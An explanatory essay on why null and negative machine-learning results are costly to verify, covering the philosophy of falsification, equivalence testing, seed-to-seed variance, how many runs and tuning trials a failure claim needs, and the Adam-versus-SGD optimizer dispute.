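# Why null and negative experimental results are costly to verify

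## What does a negative result claim, and why is it harder to check than a success?

An experiment has a null result when it detects no effect, or no difference between two conditions. A negative result is a finding that a method does not do what its designers wanted. Both are common in machine learning, and they influence the field's direction because researchers drop ideas that seem to have failed. To verify a result, a second party has to decide whether to believe it, and for a failure this can take more work than the original experiment.

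Suppose a team compares a new way of training an image classifier with a baseline, the existing method that the new one ought to beat. The baseline labels 81.0 per cent of the test images correctly. The team runs the new method three times and gets 80.6, 81.3 and 80.9 per cent. After these three runs, it reports that the method does not work.

Every such run needs hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training and that training does not adjust. One example is the learning rate, which controls how much the model's internal numbers change at each step. A complete set of these choices is called a configuration. The team tried only one configuration, which it copied from the baseline. It ran that configuration three times, changing only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training images.

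The three scores are a null result because they show no difference from the baseline that the team could detect. "The method does not work" is a negative result, which is a stronger claim. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) use a weaker definition in *Position*, a paper that urges the field to publish more of its failures. They call a result negative whenever the experimenter cannot reject the null hypothesis that a new method is not significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. By that definition, the team already has a negative result. But failing to reject a hypothesis is a poor reason to believe it. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, use the statistician Sander Greenland's term "nullism" for the habit of treating an unrefuted null hypothesis as true. The stronger claim, that the method does not work, is the one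 that matters when people decide whether to abandon an idea, and it is hard to check.

### One working case against every reasonable case

"This method works" usually means that at least one configuration of it works. Let C be the set of configurations that a competent person might try, and let W(c) mean that the method beats the baseline by a useful amount under configuration c. The claim of success is then ∃c ∈ C: W(c), and a researcher can support it by publishing a single configuration that others can rerun. A team that reports a negative result after testing one configuration is claiming that no configuration works, ∀c ∈ C: ¬W(c), but has shown at most that W fails for the one it tested.

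In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) distinguished strictly existential statements, such as "there are white ravens", from strictly universal ones, such as "all ravens are black". One observation can verify an existential statement and none can refute it, while the reverse holds for a universal statement. He called both kinds "unilaterally decidable" because "we cannot search the whole world". He also pointed out that any universal law can be restated as a claim that something does not exist. The conservation of energy, for instance, becomes the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. The team's claim is also that something does not exist.

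Popper's book also gives the example of hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists searched for it, but every attempt failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The chemists may have reported their earlier searches accurately, but those reports were very weak evidence that the element did not exist.

Popper's scheme fits machine learning imperfectly, because his laws cover all places and times, while C is a much smaller set. Popper himself set apart universal claims about a finite class, such as the claim that everyone now alive is under eight feet tall. Given enough time, one can check such a claim case by case. A search space, meaning the set of configurations that an experimenter was prepared to try, is often a finite grid, so the same is true of it in principle. But five hyperparameters with ten values each make 100,000 configurations,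 and nobody trains 100,000 models to show that a method fails. The boundary of C is also open to dispute, since a defender of the method can always name a plausible configuration just outside the grid.

Scores also vary between runs. A configuration that scores 81.3 with one random seed may score 80.6 with the next, so even a claim of success needs repeat runs. A claim that a small effect is absent generally needs many more than three runs.

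### What else could have produced the failure

One difficulty is that the team tried only one configuration. Even in that configuration, something other than the method may have caused the poor score.

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with all the other assumptions that go into the prediction. One of his main examples is a null result. Franz Neumann had proposed that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and form alternating dark and light bands. He set up the experiment, no bands appeared, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic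 energy of the vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the coating on a photographic plate registers that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by measuring intensity with the average potential energy instead.

Let H be the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions, and P the prediction that follows from all of them together. If P turns out false, at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but we cannot deduce which from this alone.

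In the team's experiment, H is that the new method improves the classifier, and P is that it scores higher than the baseline. P follows from H only under at least four auxiliary assumptions, any of which could be false. Three runs may be too few to distinguish a small improvement from the variation between seeds. The hyperparameters came from the baseline and may put the new method at a disadvantage. The code may contain a mistake, in which case the team never ran the method it described. The model and the dataset may be too small to show a benefit that appears only at a larger scale.

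These possibilities do arise in practice. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents (systems that plan and run experiments), describes an agent that ran out of memory during a test and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It ran out because the code was building a large matrix it did not need. Once the agent replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

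Duhem was too pessimistic about what experimenters can do. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer where an illness lies from the symptoms of the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a philosophical study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, replies that particle physicists test their auxiliary assumptions separately. They had tested some of them extensively before the Large Hadron Collider existed, and could test others on site because the experiments there overlap.

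Software breaks at least as easily. A useful check is the positive control, a test on a case where the experimenter already knows the effect exists, which shows whether the experiment can detect it. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test tasks for AI agents, recommends a similar check, which is to run the task with a solution known to be correct and then study the agents' failures until it is clear that a flaw in the task did not cause them. The team could run a training method with a well-established benefit through the same code. If that method showed no gain either, the three scores would provide almost no information about the new method.

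Recording why each run failed also helps. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can work out the laws of simulated worlds, sorts failed runs by cause. In some, the agent proposed a wrong law. In others, the grading software could not read the agent's answer, or the run crashed before the agent gave one. Only the wrong laws count as evidence about the agent's scientific reasoning. This sorting handles Duhem's problem only for the faults that someone thought to look for.

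Much of the work of verifying a failure is checking each auxiliary assumption separately. Most of these checks are unnecessary for a success, because if the improvement is real, the runs, settings, code and scale must have been good enough to produce it.

### Where the asymmetry weakens

A reported improvement may not be real. Karl and colleagues argue that positive results are open to doubts similar to those raised about negative ones, which may only reflect poor tuning, the wrong test problem or faulty code. A tiny gain may depend on one lucky setting or a favorable choice of datasets. They allow that coding errors are more often behind failures, while heavy tuning or extra computing power is more often behind successes. A success can also be spurious because test examples leaked into the training data, so the model had already seen the answers.

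The more interesting problem is that the baseline may be weak. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Melis and others, which found that standard LSTM networks, an older design for handling text and other sequences, outperformed more recent models once the researchers had properly regularized them (restrained them from fitting the training data too closely). Earlier comparisons had favored the newer models because the LSTMs were poorly regularized.

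This affects the logic given above, which treated the baseline's score as fixed. Let S(M, c) be the score of the new method M under configuration c, and S(B, b) the score of the baseline B under its own configuration b. A fair claim that M beats B is then

∃c ∀b: S(M, c) > S(B, b),

while the claim that M fails to beat B is

∃b ∀c: S(B, b) ≥ S(M, c).

Like a negative result, a claim that a method beats a baseline includes a universal claim: that no setting of the baseline would do as well. Melis and colleagues overturned claims of this kind by finding better settings for the baselines.

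So for comparisons, logical form alone cannot explain the asymmetry. The remaining difference is how thoroughly people have searched. An established baseline has usually had years of attention from many groups, whereas a new method that disappoints may have had only brief attention from one. Karl and colleagues observe that researchers tend to abandon such methods quickly because a paper about them is unlikely to get published. There are many exceptions. Herrmann and colleagues point out that within a single paper, the authors often know their own method far better than its competitors, and in those cases the baseline gets too little tuning.

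*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) treats the two directions together. It imagines a demon that controls how a researcher searches for hyperparameters, and asks whether the demon could lead the researcher to conclude p within a time budget t, and could also, by a different search, lead the researcher to conclude not-p. A procedure is safe from this only if

¬(◇ₜ B p ∧ ◇ₜ B ¬p),

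where ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring this about within expected time t" and B means "the researcher concludes". The condition makes no distinction between "the method wins" and "the method fails".

Checking a success can also produce a negative result. If a second party reruns an experiment and the reported improvement does not appear, that failure has more than one possible explanation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, describes a number that "wouldn't reproduce" because a software library the experiment depended on had changed. In *RECLAIM* (2026), where AI agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, the most common process fault was that the agent rebuilt the work but did not check the result. A language model labeled 63 of 400 runs as having this fault, and those runs are not evidence against the papers.

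Some negative results, though, are easy to check. An impossibility proof covers every configuration in one argument, and the checker can follow the steps without training anything. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, which in machine learning are often drastic simplifications, and a checker who finds no error has not shown that there is none. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models to check work in economic theory, describes such a verifier as having only failed to refute the claim "on the attempts made".

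A counterexample takes even less work to check. Karl and colleagues count adversarial examples among the field's influential negative results. These are images with small alterations that make a network misclassify what it would otherwise get right. One such image refutes the claim that the network withstands all alterations of that size. Although the result is negative, it claims that something exists, so others can check it by feeding in the same image.

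Large and consistent harm is also easy to confirm, up to a point. If the new method had scored 40 per cent with every seed, nobody would ask for more runs, but they would suspect the code. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), which presents an AI system that runs its own machine learning experiments, reports a model that predicted zero everywhere. The system traced the fault to the way the code maintained and evaluated a running average of the model's weights. Such a collapse counts against the method itself only if it persists across several configurations and in code that someone else has written.

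The last case that is easy to check is a claim limited to the experiment itself. The same ARTS system raised the image resolution on one task and saw its score fall from 0.932 to 0.906. It concluded only that higher resolution would need better cropping, augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or regularization to help. The team with the image classifier could likewise have written that it detected no improvement at the baseline's configuration over three seeds. Anyone could check that claim with three more runs, but it would give other researchers much less reason to drop the method.

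## How many runs does it take to show that an effect is absent?

The new image classifier averaged 80.9 per cent over three runs, against 81.0 for the baseline. Suppose that the baseline's figure is also an average of three runs, and that both methods vary equally between seeds. The three new scores have a standard deviation s, which measures how far they scatter around their average, of about 0.35 points. We can use these numbers to work out what the team has shown, and how many more runs it would need to show that the method brings no useful gain.

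### What "not significant" leaves open

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the two methods have the same true average. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true, and by convention researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The team's p-value is about 0.83, so its scores are consistent with the method doing nothing, but also with it helping a little. The 95 per cent confidence interval contains every true difference that the test would not reject, and here it runs from 0.9 points worse than the baseline to 0.7 points better.

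*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a clinical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators calculated in their own report that they needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile, the trial would have had only a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

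Altman and Bland also give the example of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five of which found a significant effect. Anyone who judged the drugs by counting significant results would have given up on them. When other researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 per cent. Altman and Bland blame the non-significant trials for a long delay before doctors recognised the value of the main drug, streptokinase.

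Researchers still often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that an effect is absent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of the articles that concluded there was no effect relied on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, count this mistake among the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

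### Power and the smallest detectable effect

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With three runs per group, the team's experiment has about 27 per cent power to detect a true gain of half a point, so it would miss such a gain roughly three times in four.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that an experiment would detect with a chosen power, usually 80 per cent. For the team it is about 1.1 points, or 3.1 times s. The test could easily miss a real gain smaller than that.

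The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. If each group has n runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the standard deviation it would show if one repeated the whole experiment many times) of s√(2/n). To be significant at the 5 per cent level, an observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true difference d must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. So d must equal 2.80 × s√(2/n), which gives

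n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d².

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* applies this formula to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. In that case s was about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points requires 16 seeds per group and a gain of 2 points requires 99. Many published gains in the field are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

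### Testing for equivalence

High power makes a null result more informative, but a non-significant result from a test with 80 per cent power does not prove that an effect is absent. Drug regulators used to accept such results as sufficient. A company that wanted to sell a generic drug had to show that the generic delivered the same amount of the active substance to the blood as the original. The standard evidence was a test that found no significant difference and was estimated to have 80 per cent power to detect a difference large enough to matter.

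Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this rule can favor worse data. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) gives an example in which any difference under 20 units is harmless and a study observes a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the company may declare the drugs equivalent. If a more careful study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the company cannot declare them equivalent, even though this study gives much stronger evidence that the true difference is under 20.

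His alternative reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes that a difference large enough to matter exists, and the data have to rule it out. The equivalence margin m is the largest difference that would still count as no difference for the purpose at hand. The procedure, known as two one-sided tests, goes like this:

1. Choose m before looking at the results.
2. Calculate D, the new method's average minus the baseline's, and its standard error SE.
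3. Test whether the new method could be worse by m or more, using t₁ = (D + m)/SE.
4. Test whether it could be better by m or more, using t₂ = (D − m)/SE.
5. Conclude that the methods are equivalent only if t₁ is above the critical value for a one-sided 5 per cent test and t₂ is below minus that value.

Both tests must succeed, and the true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5 per cent. An equivalent shortcut is to calculate the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −m and m.

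Suppose the team considers any difference under half a point negligible. Its D is −0.07 and its SE is 0.29, so t₁ is 1.51 and t₂ is −1.98. Both tests fail because neither value reaches 2.13 in magnitude, the critical value with three runs per group. The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.68 to 0.54, slightly past the margin on both sides. The team has shown neither a difference nor equivalence, so its result is inconclusive.

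With more data, a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. This is a valid negative result, but a reader who looks only for significance would mistake it for a success.

Lakens gives an example of the procedure working. A psychology experiment with 21 people per condition had reported that exposure to organic food made people harsher in their moral judgments. A replication with more than four times as many people per condition (95 in one and 89 in the other) found almost no difference. Both one-sided tests were significant, the weaker one with p = 0.004, which ruled out a difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction on a seven-point scale.

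### The run counts

For equivalence the calculation changes in two places. A one-sided 5 per cent test has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. And when the true difference is zero, bad luck can push the observed difference past either margin, so the 20 per cent risk of failure has to be divided between the two sides. That raises the second number from 0.84 to 1.28. The formula, which Lakens gives in a standardized form, becomes

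n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² s²/m² ≈ 17.1 s²/m².

Suppose a method is expected to improve the score by one standard deviation, so d = s, and an improvement half that size would still be worth having, so m = s/2. Detecting the improvement takes 16 runs per group, while showing that the difference lies within the margin takes 69. When effects are large, both numbers are so small that the formulas need a correction for estimating s from few runs. If d = 3s and m = 1.5s, the corrected counts are about 4 and 9.

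The figures of 16 and 69 are for differences of unequal size, so the table below compares the two tasks at the same size, with 80 per cent power and no small-sample corrections. The last column is for the claim that the new method is not better by the margin or more, which allows for it being much worse.

| Size of difference | Runs per group to detect it | Runs per group to show equivalence within it | Runs per group to rule out a gain that large |
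|---|---|---|---|
| s | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| s/2 | 63 | 69 | 50 |
| s/4 | 252 | 275 | 198 |
| s/10 | 1,570 | 1,713 | 1,237 |

Showing that an effect of a given size is absent takes about as many runs as detecting an effect of that size. The last column requires slightly fewer runs, and it is often the one that matters for a negative result, because a team that wants to drop a method rarely cares how much worse than the baseline it is. In the example above, ruling out a useful gain would take 50 runs, compared with 16.

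A negative result usually takes more runs than a positive one because it has to rule out smaller effects. A successful method often improves on the baseline by more than the smallest useful amount, and its inventors need only enough runs to detect that larger improvement. Someone who claims that there is no useful improvement has to rule out even the smallest useful one. If that is half the size of the improvement a successful method gives, ruling it out takes about four times as many runs, and if it is a fifth of the size, about twenty-five times as many.

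These counts also assume that the true difference is exactly zero, which is the most favorable case. If the method helps by half the margin, the claim that it brings no useful gain is still true, but the observed differences center much closer to the upper limit. The required number then rises to about 49.5 s²/m² runs per group, or 198 when m = s/2. Many ideas in machine learning probably help slightly, so this case may be the common one.

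Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. If each run of the new method uses the same starting weights and data order as a run of the baseline, some of the random variation may affect both scores and cancel in their difference. A correlation of 0.5 between paired scores halves the number of runs needed. But two methods can respond very differently to the same starting point, so the experimenter has to measure the correlation before relying on it.

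A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is no effect divided by their probability if there is one, so a value of 10 means that the data favor "no effect" ten to one. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends Bayes factors for questions about the absence of any effect, and equivalence tests or intervals for the absence of a meaningful one. Calculating a Bayes factor requires stating in advance which effect sizes would be plausible if the method worked, and the result depends on that choice. It can also require many runs. If plausible effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, and the two groups happen to have identical averages, the factor is √(1 + n/2), so reaching 3 takes 16 runs per group and reaching 10 takes 198.

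### Who should choose the margin

The team cannot set m to zero, however many runs it does. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the whole population, and a training method has a practically endless population of possible runs. Few other decisions in the experiment affect the number of runs as much as the choice of m. With s at 0.35 points, a margin of half a point needs about 10 runs per group after the small-sample correction, a quarter of a point needs about 35, and a tenth of a point needs more than 200.

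Schuirmann wrote that experts in pharmaceutics and medicine set the margin, "not … the statistician". For back pain, researchers have put the smallest important difference at 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better instead of the same. Tomek and colleagues suggest several questions for finding such a number, including how large an effect would make a researcher pursue the topic further.

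In machine learning, the people who will adopt or abandon a method are best placed to decide how small a difference is too small to matter. A gain of 0.2 points may be worthless if the method doubles the cost of training, but well worth having if the method is free. They need to set this margin before the runs start, since anyone can find a margin wide enough to cover results they have already seen. A team should also publish the interval for the difference along with its verdict, so that later readers with other uses in mind can compare the interval with their own margins.

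For fields with no agreed margin, Lakens suggests as a fallback the smallest effect that the available resources can reliably test for. This is better than having no margin, and it makes the limits of a study visible, but I would not want anyone to drop an idea because of it. With three runs per group, the smallest margin that gives 80 per cent power is about 2.9s, which for the team is one point. That margin is set by the team's budget, and a smaller gain might still be useful.

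### How much scores vary between seeds

Every run count so far depends on s, which few people measured for a long time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five, and a test comparing the sets gave p = 0.0016, as if two different methods had produced them. One such split proves little, because there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two fives and some will look different by chance. But in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer got a similar result on the same task, with p = 0.031 when they compared two algorithms with the same true performance using five seeds each. They recommended calculating the number of seeds in advance from the desired power.

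*CRAX* (2026), a set of reinforcement learning tasks, cites Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on how sensitive results are to the number of seeds, and demonstrates this with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With only three seeds, the confidence bands of the competing methods overlapped for most of training, so their order was unclear. Using more than five seeds narrowed the bands only a little on most tasks. Five seeds may be enough to rank methods whose scores are far apart, but in an equivalence test they can exclude only differences of about two standard deviations (across seeds) or more.

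Language models have the same problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the researchers kept only the solutions that reached its most common answer. They ran the whole procedure with three random seeds, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

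Someone who had run only one seed could have reported a success from the +4.0 seed or harm from the −2.8 seed. The average change is almost exactly zero, but this doesn't establish a null result, because the standard deviation is 3.5 points and a 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about −9 to +9. All the runs start from the same model, so a single group is enough and the constant in the equivalence formula halves to 8.6. Even so, it would take about 27 training runs to show that the average change is within two points of zero, and about 107 to show that it is within one point.

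Xu and colleagues scored the +4.0 seed on 1,163 problems but the other two on only 175 of them, which complicates the comparison. When they restricted all three to the same 175, one seed still showed a net gain in problems solved and the other two a net loss. The sign also varied between seeds on a second test, which used competition problems. There, the same kind of training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points. In contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised accuracy on that test by 13 to 16 points with every seed, so three runs were plenty to show that this method worked.

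Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) wasted several weeks because they did not know s, the standard deviation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they were training language models to reason in Greek and saw no improvement in accuracy, so they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Then they repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. To detect their largest effect with 90 per cent power, they would have needed about 11 seeds per group, and for an effect of 3.2 points, about 40. They did not have the resources to run either number.

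Two of their three runs scored nearly the same, and the third scored far lower. The method seems to fail occasionally rather than produce scores that follow a bell curve, and the formulas above work poorly in that case. An average over a few seeds then depends mainly on how many of those runs failed. Reporting how often training fails, along with the typical score when it doesn't, would be more useful.

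Other experiments vary much less between runs. *LODESTAR* (2026), a method for choosing between a language model's answers, improved on its baseline by 0.0191 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three seeds. That effect is about 3.5 standard deviations, so a few runs can detect it. However, the seeds changed only how the training questions were grouped and ordered, so another team might see more variation. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), which compares three ways of adapting a small model, most standard deviations were between 0.8 and 3.1 points, but one method had a standard deviation of 7.4 on one task. Nobody can look up the standard deviation for a new experiment, and a value from a similar task may be badly wrong.

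A small pilot is also too little to determine how many runs are needed. If scores follow a bell curve, the team's three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.18 to 2.2 points. For a margin of half a point, the full test could therefore need anywhere from 3 to more than 300 runs per group. A sensible plan is to do perhaps ten runs and estimate the standard deviation again before deciding whether the full test is feasible.

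### Why extra test questions do not replace extra runs

Training is expensive and testing is usually cheap, so it is tempting to run each method once and score it on a huge test set. This removes only one source of error. If each run gets a fresh sample of q questions, the variance of its score (the square of the standard deviation) is

s² = s²(training) + s²(questions)/q.

Increasing the number of questions, q, shrinks only the second term. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 81 per cent and a training standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard deviation is 1.6 points with 1,000 questions and 1.07 with 10,000. An infinite test set would bring it down to 1.00, which would require only about 13 per cent fewer runs than 10,000 questions. When both methods answer the same questions, part of the second term cancels, so enlarging the test set helps even less.

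Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added a term for seed variation to an existing calculation of how often medical imaging papers wrongly declare one method better than another. With a standard deviation of 1 per cent between seeds, differences of about 1 per cent stayed unreliable whatever the size of the test set. They estimated seed variation from datasets with a few hundred cases, and they expect less variation on larger ones. Seed variation also limits claims that an effect is absent. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, the 90 per cent interval for the difference extends at least 2.3 points either side of the observed value, so the runs cannot show that the true difference lies within any smaller margin.

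In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues had the model answer every test problem 128 times before and after training, which is at least 22,400 answers per evaluation, and the result still changed sign depending on the seed. Pooling the problems from two of the seeds gave a significant difference between two self-training methods (p = 0.0076). They declined to rely on it because the calculation treats hundreds of problems as independent evidence when the data come from only a couple of training runs.

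Adding test questions is the right way to gather more evidence when the claim concerns one finished model. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release answers medical questions as well as the previous one doesn't need to train more models with different seeds. A claim about a training method also covers models that nobody has trained yet, and only more training runs can provide evidence about those.

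## How much tuning is enough before concluding that a method does not work?

The team with the image classifier ran its new method three times, always with settings copied from the baseline. Running more seeds would measure the method's performance with those settings more precisely, but would not show how it performs with others. A dispute over optimizers shows how much the choice of settings can matter.

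An optimizer is the rule for changing a network's weights, its adjustable internal numbers, during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a step the opposite way. A common variant, momentum, averages the gradients over recent steps. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp also give each weight its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large.

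### How Adam lost to gradient descent and then drew level

By 2017 the adaptive optimizer Adam was the default in many software packages. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared three adaptive optimizers with SGD and momentum on four tasks: classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10, predicting the text of *War and Peace* letter by letter, and two kinds of sentence parsing. They ran each experiment five times from different random starting points. On CIFAR-10, SGD misclassified 7.65 per cent of the test images and RMSProp, the best adaptive optimizer, misclassified 9.60 per cent. The standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.19 points, so the gap was about ten standard deviations and more runs would not have closed it. The gaps on the other tasks were often much smaller, but SGD or momentum came first every time.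 Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods "are not advantageous for machine learning".

Their tuning was better than most. They tried at least five learning rates per optimizer and extended the grid whenever the best one lay at its edge. They also tuned the learning rate decay and gave every optimizer the same amount of tuning. They left everything else at its default, because a grid search over all the settings would be "infeasible even with substantial industrial resources".

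One of the settings they left alone was Adam's epsilon (ε). At each step, Adam changes a weight by

−α · m / (√r + ε),

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradients and r is a running average of their squares. Adam's inventors added ε to prevent division by zero, and the usual value is 0.00000001. Wilson and colleagues omitted it from their description of the algorithms for that reason.

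But ε can do more than that, as Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, pointed out. If ε is much larger than √r, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and the step becomes roughly −(α/ε) · m. This is the momentum rule with a learning rate of α/ε. Adam can therefore imitate momentum as closely as anyone likes, and momentum turns into plain SGD when its averaging is switched off. Choi and colleagues call this an inclusion relationship: optimizer N includes optimizer M if, for every setting of M, some sequence of settings of N produces updates that get closer and closer to M's. With unlimited tuning, the more general optimizer can't do worse:

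lowest error of Adam ≤ lowest error of momentum ≤ lowest error of SGD.

So the claim that Adam is worse than SGD can only be true when the search over Adam's settings is restricted.

The argument is useful in practice only if people can find the right settings, so Choi and colleagues tested it. For each optimizer they first searched a very wide space, then narrowed it and searched again. They checked that the best values were not near the edges of the final space, and started over when they had chosen a space badly. The budget was 10, 50 or 100 trials per optimizer, depending on the task. In their main comparison of six optimizers on four tasks, no optimizer did worse, within the error bars, than one it includes as a special case. On one language modeling task, Adam needed only 60 per cent as many steps as momentum to reach the target error. The best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude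 between tasks.

They also reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with Wilson and colleagues' released code. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam and RMSProp did worse, as before. Then they tuned ε for the adaptive optimizers and the momentum coefficient for momentum, with 24 trials per optimizer in a wide space and 16 in a narrower one. All four optimizers reached nearly the same test error.

The "nearly the same" finding is also a null result, based on five runs of each optimizer's best configuration. Five seeds can exclude differences of about two standard deviations, or roughly 0.4 points if the runs varied as much as in the original experiment. That would rule out the original gap of nearly 2 points, but not a difference of 0.3.

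The narrower search space for ε ran from a million to ten billion. Adam stopped losing because, with ε that large, it is no longer adaptive and behaves almost exactly like momentum. A different test by Choi and colleagues is better evidence for Adam as people normally use it. They left ε at its default and tuned only the learning rate and its decay schedule, using a different family of schedules from the original paper. That alone made all the optimizers perform equally well on the same task.

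The original measurements were sound, since Choi and colleagues reproduced them. But they showed only that Adam does worse with these settings tuned, not that it does worse in general. The narrower claim is still useful to someone who will only tune the learning rate with the original schedule.

When a method includes the baseline as a special case, experimenters can also check their tuning without running more experiments. Suppose the image team's method adds a penalty to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. Setting the weight to zero gives the baseline. If the tuned method then scores clearly below the tuned baseline, the team knows its search missed something, because at least one setting would have tied. For such a method, the negative claim worth testing is that it never does usefully better than the baseline.

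*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper et al., 2021) describes an imaginary demon that chooses which hyperparameters a researcher varies, over what range, and how finely. In this dispute, an honest researcher would conclude that SGD beats Adam on the task if the demon fixed ε and offered the original grid, but would reject that claim by the same standards if the demon let ε vary. Forty trials per optimizer are enough to produce the rejection, so the demon can produce either conclusion with any time budget that allows that many. A researcher can prevent this by concluding that SGD beats Adam only when no reasonable search within the time budget would have led to the opposite conclusion, which often means drawing no conclusion.

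### How many failed configurations rule out a method?

Random search makes it possible to put a number on how thorough a failed search was. Suppose that a fraction v of the search space works. A configuration drawn at random fails with probability 1 − v, and n independent draws all fail with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. To rule out that a fraction v or more works, at 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

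n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v), or roughly 3/v when v is small.

If 5 per cent of the search space works, 59 failures in a row would be surprising. If only 1 per cent works, it would take 299 failures to be as surprising. A single failed configuration, which is all the image team has, excludes only the possibility that more than 95 per cent of the space works. Even ten failures are consistent with up to 26 per cent of it working.

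This calculation assumes that a good configuration performs well in every run. If it does so in only a fraction q of runs, a random trial succeeds with probability vq, so vq replaces v in the formula. The last column of the table uses q = 1/2.

| Fraction of the space that works | Failures needed if a good configuration always succeeds | Failures needed if it succeeds in half of its runs |
|---|---|---|
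| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

With a fixed number of runs, trying new configurations is better than repeating old ones. Suppose 5 per cent of configurations can work, and each of those has a one-half chance of succeeding on any run. Running 118 configurations once each leaves about a 5 per cent chance of missing every success, while running 59 configurations twice each leaves about a 10 per cent chance.

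For small gains, q can be much lower. For a gain of half a point, it is about 27 per cent, which is the power of the team's three runs per method. If 5 per cent of the space gives such a gain, the team would need to try 221 configurations with three runs each, or 663 runs, to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one significant result at a good configuration. Running that many tests would also produce several significant results from configurations that do nothing.

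How large v is depends on how wide a space the experimenter draws. If the good values of each hyperparameter take up a tenth of its range, then v is 10 per cent with one hyperparameter, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. The search for ε by Choi and colleagues gives a real example. Their wide space covered twenty powers of ten for ε and six for the ratio α/ε. Their final space covered four and two. So the region they ended up with took up 4/20 × 2/6, or one fifteenth, of the region they started with. Independent random draws would need 44 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of landing in it at least once, and 24 trials would have about an 81 per cent chance. (They used quasi-random search, which spreads trials more evenly than independent draws, so these figures are only approximate.)

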